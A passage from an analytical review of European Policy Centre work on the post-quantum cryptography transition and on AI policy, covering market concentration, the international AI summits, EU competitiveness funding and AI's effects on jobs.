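These sums look small for the task. She quotes a White House estimate of $7.1 billion for US federal agencies alone, several times Digital Europe's cybersecurity budget. InvestEU is also a poor source of funding for a ministry replacing old software, since its guarantee encourages investment in projects that earn a return.

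Her seven recommendations were to raise awareness, adopt a "dual roadmap" for post-quantum cryptography and quantum key distribution, organise the transition through NIS 2, require quantum-safe products in public procurement, distribute money through the Competence Centre, draw on InvestEU and Digital Europe, and add quantum safety to EU cybersecurity certification. The roadmap called for risk assessments in 2025, a toolbox for member states by that autumn, and proof by the end of 2027 that all sensitive information held by essential services and public administrations had post-quantum protection.

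The dual roadmap is the most disputable of the seven. Rodríguez herself reports that France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands called key distribution unsuitable for most practical uses in January 2024, and that the US National Security Agency also preferred post-quantum cryptography. She replies that a second kind of protection would be valuable if the new algorithms failed, as they might one day. That possibility justifies funding research, but it is a weak reason to put an immature technology on the same roadmap as an urgent software migration.

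### What the EU did next

In April 2024, the Commission recommended that member states draw up a joint roadmap for post-quantum cryptography. Commission recommendations aren't binding, though Rodríguez describes this one as "mandating" national strategies. The NIS Cooperation Group, where member states coordinate cybersecurity policy with the Commission and ENISA, published the roadmap in June 2025. Under the roadmap, every member state should begin the transition by the end of 2026 and finish it by the end of 2030 for high-risk uses and by the end of 2035 for medium-risk uses.

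| Rodríguez's recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Coordinated plan with deadlines (2023) | Largely adopted, as a non-binding roadmap |
| Expert group within ENISA (2023) | National experts did form a group, but under the NIS Cooperation Group |
| Priorities and cryptographic agility (2023) | The roadmap ranks uses by risk and supports agility |
| Dual roadmap with key distribution (2025) | The roadmap covers post-quantum cryptography only; EuroQCI continues separately |
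| Essential services and administrations protected by the end of 2027 (2025) | High-risk uses have until the end of 2030 |

The 2023 paper did well on this test, and the 2025 paper did less well. Neither result is strong evidence of how much influence the papers had, because the four governments' statement, the American programme and NIST's standards all pushed the EU in the same direction, and several of those mattered more in Brussels than a think tank paper.

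The 2027 deadline was probably unrealistic, as it was less than three years after publication. The 2030 deadline is also demanding, because an organisation that needs eight years and starts at the end of 2026 will finish in 2034.

### The findings of late 2026

Two sets of results from AI companies have since strengthened the case for an early switch. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published work on lattices by one of its internal models, including a new quantum attack on certain structured-lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, said in its initial assessment that the attack did not break the main US post-quantum standards. It expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue the switch. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

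On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, saw no immediate threat to the public, and said the newer US post-quantum standards were unaffected. Both companies brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography to the first half of 2027.

The third number in Mosca's rule is usually the time until a quantum computer arrives. A mathematical shortcut that works on ordinary computers would break the encryption just as well, and could come sooner. The lattice results also support Rodríguez's advice on agility, because an organisation may one day have to replace its new algorithms too.

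### The Draghi report and the sponsor

In its annual report for 2024, the European Policy Centre says that Mario Draghi's report on the EU economy recognised its "leading analysis" of quantum value chains and cybersecurity, but it doesn't cite a passage. The detailed volume of Draghi's report, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), has no separate chapter on quantum technology; the closest heading is "Computing and AI". Any recognition must concern the 2023 papers, since Rodríguez's second paper came out four months after Draghi's report. The EPC makes a stronger claim about a paper on mid-sized companies, which it says formed the basis of recommendations by Draghi. Its vaguer wording about quantum suggests that Draghi's report only mentioned or cited that work.

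Quantum Delta NL has an interest in the subject, as its work includes developing start-ups. It reports that it was awarded €615 million by the Dutch National Growth Fund in 2021 (Quantum Delta NL, 2025). According to the European Policy Centre, it contributed €43,000 to EPC projects in 2024, just over 1% of the EPC's programme support that year.

Post-quantum cryptography is software for ordinary computers, so the sponsor's start-ups gain little from it directly. But in *Delivering on Draghi after Munich*, an EPC paper of April 2025, the sponsor's strategic partnerships lead gave a commercial reason for switching to it quickly. Mans (2025) warned that private investment would probably slow if people came to see quantum computing as a security risk. He also wanted a "made-in-Europe" push for quantum-enabled encryption.

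Key distribution, however, needs the sort of hardware that quantum companies sell. In her first paper, Rodríguez criticised the EU's focus on it, which is evidence of independence. In her second, she was much more favourable, asking for more investment and calling quantum networks "fundamental" to secure government communications. The sponsor may not have influenced this change, as the technology had advanced and she still put post-quantum cryptography first.

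Both of her papers disclose Quantum Delta NL's support near the front, though not the amount. The second also thanks Jesse Robbers and Ulrich Mans for "valuable input" without mentioning their ties to the sponsor. Mans's paper names his employer but not its support for the EPC's quantum project.

The EPC could easily publish more about who takes part. CEPS ran its own task force on the quantum-safe transition and listed all the participants in its report, including eleven private organisations and eleven EU institutions and agencies (CEPS, 2025).

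## Work on artificial intelligence: regulation, market power, industry and jobs

The EPC's publications on AI have three main themes. Riekeles and his co-authors argue that AI is dangerous partly because a few large American companies control it. Torchio and others want Europe to develop and use more AI. Analysts in the social programme, HSR, study how AI affects jobs and healthcare. The first two positions can conflict, because punishing the American companies may slow the spread of their products, which are often the best available.

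### From market power to danger

Riekeles took up the subject on 18 April 2023, when the European Policy Centre published his Commentary "AI has escaped the 'sandbox' — can it still be regulated?" ChatGPT had been out for less than five months, and the EU was still negotiating the AI Act.

He returned to it that November with Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Riekeles and von Thun (2023), in *AI won't be safe until we rein in Big Tech*, a Commentary of 22 November, responded to the turmoil at OpenAI, whose board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then agreed to take him back. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

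1. Large AI models need computing power, data and expertise, and a handful of companies control all three.
2. Smaller developers therefore sell themselves to those companies or accept one-sided deals. Examples are Google's purchase of DeepMind and OpenAI's $13 billion partnership with Microsoft.
3. The large companies also run the leading search engines, browsers and cloud services, and can use them to steer people towards their own AI. More users bring more data and lower costs, which attract more users, until a few companies hold most of the market.
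4. Those companies can then decide how fast AI develops and in what direction, and can exploit the businesses and people who depend on them.
5. Many products rely on each large model, so a bias or error in the model spreads to all of them.
6. Governments can't rely on the companies to police themselves.

Governments should investigate deals between large companies and AI start-ups, break up the anti-competitive ones, and place strict duties on dominant developers.

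The forecast in the third step has only partly come true. Google is one of the leading developers in late 2026, but so are OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which dominated an older market. Both still depend on the big cloud companies for computing power, so the first two steps have proved more accurate.

The OpenAI affair is a good reason to doubt self-regulation, since the board had the formal power to remove the chief executive but couldn't make the removal last. It is weaker evidence about market concentration, because the same dispute could have happened at a company with many rivals.

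The conclusion also doesn't follow from the fourth step, because a company can overcharge its customers without making anything unsafe. Von Thun partly addressed this in *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*, published by Tech Policy Press. He argued that AI rules work better once governments have curbed monopolies, because companies then have less power to evade or distort the rules. This seems to be the strongest link between market power and safety, but it concerns political influence and would apply equally to a large oil or tobacco company.

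### Would more developers be safer?

It depends on the harm. Riekeles and von Thun mention the harms in the first three rows of this table but largely leave out the one in the last row.

| Harm | Likely effect of more competing developers |
|---|---|
| Exploiting customers who can't leave | Lower, because customers have alternatives |
| The same bias or error in many products | Lower, if the models really differ |
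| Customers using AI for propaganda or to spy on workers | Higher, because a customer whom one developer refuses can try another |
| Accidents from releasing a powerful model too early | Probably higher, because rivals leave less time for testing |

If each AI developer independently has a 2% chance a year of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident a year is about 6% with three developers and about 18% with ten. With ten, competition would have to cut each developer's risk to about 0.6% to bring the total back to 6%. The numbers are invented, but competition would have to make developers much more careful just to keep the total risk from rising, and it may well make them less careful. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, warned that the international race to invest in AI, which started in early 2025,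 was likely to heighten the risks.

A regulator can also inspect five companies more easily than fifty, but as von Thun argues, five very rich companies can put more pressure on it.

Riekeles and von Thun concede that even a competitive market would have few providers, because large models cost so much to train and run. This matters more than they allow, because if there will only ever be a few developers, safety has to come mostly from the duties placed on them, with competition policy in a supporting role.

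They suggest two kinds of duty. The first is a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's obligation to put a client's interests first, an idea they credit to Jack Balkin of Yale and Luigi Zingales of Chicago. It is unclear how this would work when an employer uses a model to monitor staff, since the employer and the staff want different things. The second would come from treating dominant companies as public utilities, perhaps through the Digital Markets Act, and requiring them to serve customers fairly and operate safely. Governments usually regulate a business this way after accepting that it will stay a monopoly, so the proposal fits awkwardly with breaking up deals to prevent monopolies.

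The Commentary's title is therefore too strong. A more defensible claim would be that large developers need strict safety duties, and that competition policy can help stop them becoming too powerful to regulate.

### The Paris summit and Trump's return

Torchio and Tasin judged the international AI summits much more favourably than Riekeles and von Thun, who had complained that the first one, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, fixated on remote existential risks and did nothing about dominant companies. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio 2025), a Commentary written with Tasin and published on 14 February, credited Bletchley with a declaration by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and with the first government institutes for AI safety. At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU promised to set up such institutes and connect them in a network.

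This progress stalled at the third summit, in Paris. Sixty signatories backed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. The American delegation objected to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the United Nations. The statement contained no substantial commitments on safety, although the finished International AI Safety Report had just come out.

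Torchio and Tasin proposed that Europe respond with "ambition, partnership and enforcement". They wanted Europe to treat the new enthusiasm for growth as an opportunity, keep working through the summits with countries such as Brazil, India and China, and stand by its laws. They didn't discuss what to do when ambition and enforcement conflict. They opposed withdrawing the AI Liability Directive, a proposal to make it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from AI, but the Commission withdrew it later that year.

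Riekeles and von Thun moved from AI safety to the power of American technology companies in general. Von Thun and Folkman published an op-ed, "How the EU should stand up to Trump's Tech Bros oligarchy", on 28 January 2025. A month later, Riekeles, von Thun and Pencho Kuzev of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung published a longer paper, *Doubling down, not backing down* (Riekeles 2025), on digital sovereignty after American officials had threatened Europe over its technology laws.

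The authors thought that any concession would invite more threats. They wanted the EU to continue its investigations and be ready to go further by banning platforms that break the law, splitting up monopolies, or using the Anti-Coercion Instrument. This 2023 law lets the EU restrict trade and investment with a country that uses economic pressure to change EU policy.

Their six actions were to:

- treat the dominance of the large companies as a threat to democracy, security and sovereignty
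- coordinate enforcement across the EU's institutions
- spend far more on enforcement, partly from new levies on the companies
- give civil society groups a formal role
- set up a new committee in the European Parliament
- work with other countries under similar pressure, such as Canada, Brazil and Japan

More enforcement staff and better coordination would be useful whatever one thinks of break-ups. A new committee seems less likely to change anything.

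The paper's main evidence of European leverage is that the United States exported $283 billion in digitally deliverable services to Europe in 2021, almost twice what it imported in return. American companies have a lot to lose, but the figure overstates the platforms' share because it includes anything a seller can deliver online, such as finance and consulting. It also reflects how much Europeans rely on American services.

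The EU partly followed this advice. The Commission fined Apple, Meta, Google and X in 2025, but it didn't ban or break up any of them. In 2026, in Tagesspiegel Background's *Von der Leyen's DMA policy jeopardizes Europe's sovereignty*, von Thun's institute accused Commission President Ursula von der Leyen of intervening to prevent a billion-euro fine on Google. The institute relied on media reports and has campaigned for such fines, but its accusation fits the pattern Riekeles had warned about.

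### Money, skills and talent

The EPC's most detailed work on AI and competitiveness came from the social programme. *Going beyond the AI Act* (Grossi, Torchio and Técourt, Policy Brief, 18 June 2024) argued that Europe had strong rules and a large market but lacked the means to compete. The Digital Europe Programme offered €2.1 billion for AI research and development over 2021-2027, and other EU sources added €665 million. The US government spent $3.2 billion on AI in 2023 alone, and the United States accounted for 70% of that year's private AI investment.

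This comparison understates the gap because the €2.1 billion is spread over seven years, or €300 million a year. But it also leaves out spending by national governments, which would narrow the gap.

On skills, the brief reports that at least 62% of companies, presumably counting only those that tried, had difficulty hiring information technology specialists in 2021. European science and engineering graduates also tend to leave for countries such as the United States because of low wages and poorly funded research at home. Others move from poorer European regions to richer ones. Each of the 27 member states had written its own AI strategy, and the Commission's attempts to coordinate them produced websites that were often incomplete or out of date.

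Grossi and colleagues made thirteen proposals. They wanted the EU to finish the Capital Markets Union, a ten-year-old plan to let investment flow freely between member states. They also wanted a European cloud, free AI training in many languages, and recognition of vocational qualifications across borders.

Their most original idea was to specialise in small language models, which need less money and computing power and could serve languages that the large developers neglect. This is sensible, but it is only a niche, because a company choosing a model for legal or engineering work will still compare it with the best American one.

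Some of the other proposals were less practical. Two relied on the EU's 2021-2027 budget, which was almost half over, and its pandemic recovery fund, which had to make its last payments by the end of 2026. Another was to extend the Digital Markets Act to foreign cloud companies and possibly AI companies. The act already covered cloud computing, so the obstacle there was that the Commission hadn't designated any company for its cloud services.

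The brief also defends the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models as good for European industry. It argues that most European companies will build on foreign models, so duties on the original developers will fall mainly on companies outside Europe. This is true but incomplete, because those developers can respond by raising prices or releasing their products later in Europe.

Torchio returned to funding in April 2025, when the Commission announced its AI Continent Action Plan. The plan had five priorities: computing infrastructure, data, adoption by industry and government, skills, and simpler compliance with the AI Act. In a Flash Analysis of 10 April, *A first look at the EU's AI Continent Action Plan*, Torchio (2025) called the plan a step in the right direction but noted that only 10% of the €200 billion in its headline investment scheme was new money. The rest came from existing digital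 funds and partnerships with companies. She doubted that the training measures matched the skills gap and worried that simplification would turn into deregulation.

Even 10% is €20 billion, far more than the sums in the 2024 brief. That money was for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. These centres help companies that build models more than companies that use them.

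Outside analysts shared some of her doubts. *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU?* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, found that the EU's strategy largely copied the American model without American levels of investment. A year after the plan's launch, getting organisations to build AI into their core work had become a central priority, according to Interoperable Europe's *New EU reports mark one year of the AI Continent Action Plan*. The Commission was also still investing in infrastructure. In mid-2026 it proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*.

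Two of the EPC's late-2026 pieces belong to the same line of work. *Industrial AI will require New Deal ambition* offers "Key directions for industrial AI in 2027", according to its summary. *The AI revolution could make or break European integration* is about why Europe needs a common AI agenda and what it should contain. Grossi and colleagues had already blamed separate national strategies for Europe's weakness, so the EPC's call for a common agenda is at least two years old.

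### Jobs, skills and hospitals

Earlier EPC research concluded that AI was more likely to help people do their jobs (augmentation) than to replace them (automation). Grossi and colleagues took this as settled in June 2024 and moved on to competitiveness.

HSR has since reopened the question. In *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market*, a Policy Brief of 19 March, Valetto, Kuiper and Goodger (2026) noted that about a third of people in the EU used generative AI in 2025 and that it was already affecting demand for labour in some sectors. Earlier automation mostly took over routine tasks, but generative AI can also do non-routine mental work, which people used to regard as fairly safe.

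The brief measures exposure and complementarity across the EU. In this kind of research, exposure is how much of a job AI could do, and complementarity is how likely AI is to support the worker rather than replace them. Judges and telephone sales staff may both be highly exposed, but a court still needs a judge to take responsibility for the ruling. Valetto and colleagues also compare the effects by country, gender, education, age and income, showing differences that a single conclusion about augmentation would hide. Their recommendations cover equality, skills, an ageing population and the welfare state.

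The 2024 conclusion looks less secure now. It was reasonable when most people used AI as a chatbot that helped with parts of a task, but AI agents can now do many whole tasks with little supervision. Augmentation can also eliminate jobs. If ten translators can each do a quarter more work, eight can handle the old workload, and the other two keep their jobs only if demand grows. This doesn't prove that replacement is now more common than augmentation, but the EPC was right to revisit the question.

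Goodger and Elizabeth Kuiper, the head of HSR, wrote about cyberattacks on hospitals in a January 2026 article for the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body. The European Policy Centre reports nearly 300 incidents in 2024, more than in any other essential sector, with major ones costing about €300,000 each. Hospitals that adopt AI will depend even more on their computer systems, so the subject is related to the EPC's earlier work on connected medical devices. Goodger also wrote with Viktoria Henkemeier on gender mainstreaming in AI, which means considering the effects on women and men at each stage of policy. A newsletter on the AI Act mentioned that piece in April 2026.

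The EPC has also held an event on skills, *Bridging the gap*, which linked readiness for AI to the Union of Skills, the Commission's training strategy. The EPC's *AI and brain capital for communication*, from autumn 2026, uses the term "brain capital", which usually refers to people's brain health and mental skills as an economic asset. It may be the Commentary that Kuiper, Świeboda and two co-authors published on 23 September, since the timing fits and Świeboda used to run the Human Brain Project.

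### Strict enforcement or fast adoption

These arguments conflict most over the large American companies. Riekeles wants the EU to be willing to ban or break them up. The competitiveness work calls for European companies to adopt AI quickly, which for now often means buying it from the same firms. In 2024, Apple and Meta both delayed AI products in Europe and blamed EU rules, which they had an interest in doing.

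The policy analyst Zach Meyers thinks the conflict is hard to avoid. In *Can digital sovereignty and European competitiveness be aligned?* (Meyers, 2026), published in January, he argued that growth requires Europe to stay open to the best foreign technology, while sovereignty requires it to support European products that can't yet compete. He compared three industrial policies:

| Policy | Main cost or condition |
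|---|---|
| Build a complete European supply, from networks and data centres to AI models and software | Heavy protection from foreign competition, and the least growth |
| Build European alternatives only where dependence is most dangerous | Some lost growth, and strict choices about priorities |
| Try to lead the world in selected new technologies | The most growth, but Europe must use foreign AI to get there |

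Meyers preferred a mixture of the second and third. Europe would remain dependent for years under either, so he wanted the EU to reduce the risk of an American "kill switch", a sudden cut-off of services such as cloud computing. The EU could require companies to store data in Europe, invest in physical assets there, or guarantee a fallback. Bruegel's *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) similarly argued in February that Europe would gain most from sound regulation and from adopting the best AI in the world, wherever it came from.

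Ryan and Riekeles argue that European companies can't compete partly because the EU hasn't enforced its own law. Under the GDPR, a company may not automatically take data that people gave it for one purpose and use it for an unrelated one. They believe that enforcing this one principle would effectively break up every American technology giant and make room for European start-ups. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Doubling Down, not Backing Down* page on the 2025 paper similarly warns that leaving monopolies alone could permanently damage Europe's chances of building its own technology industry. If this is right, enforcement and competitiveness support each other, at least in the long run.

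Enforcement also differs from the protectionism Meyers criticises most, because a foreign company that obeys the law can keep selling to European customers.

The reply is incomplete because Grossi and colleagues at the EPC traced Europe's weakness in AI to a lack of money, chips, cloud computing and skills, and enforcing privacy law provides none of these directly. Ryan and Riekeles cited DeepSeek, a successful Chinese AI company, as proof that strict rules needn't stop innovation. But China also keeps many American services out of its market, so DeepSeek's success could equally support protectionism. Ryan and Riekeles also warned that AI might be a "speculative bubble", and cited 73 scientists who had asked von der Leyen to retract her statement that AI would achieve human reasoning by 2026. AI has advanced so much in the year since that such doubts are now a weak argument for leaving the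 law unchanged.

Meyers is more convincing on the next few years, when European companies will need foreign AI whatever the EU enforces. Riekeles has the better case on the longer term, provided enforcement comes with the investment Grossi and Torchio wanted. The EU could reasonably act on both arguments by enforcing the law through fines and specific orders, and reserving bans for companies that refuse to comply.

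Ryan and Riekeles accuse Google and Meta, among others, of profiting from "ill-gotten data gains". Some of these companies are EPC members. Like Riekeles's earlier attack on the companies' lobbying, the accusation is stronger evidence that programme heads are independent than that junior analysts are.

The 2024 brief built on a project that Google supported. It names Google's parent company as a target of EU investigations only in an endnote, but it calls for tougher rules on foreign cloud and AI providers, which include Google. Google was a distant third in the cloud market, behind Amazon and Microsoft, and complained to the Commission about Microsoft's cloud practices a few months after the brief was published. Tougher rules on cloud companies could therefore have helped Google as well as hurt it.
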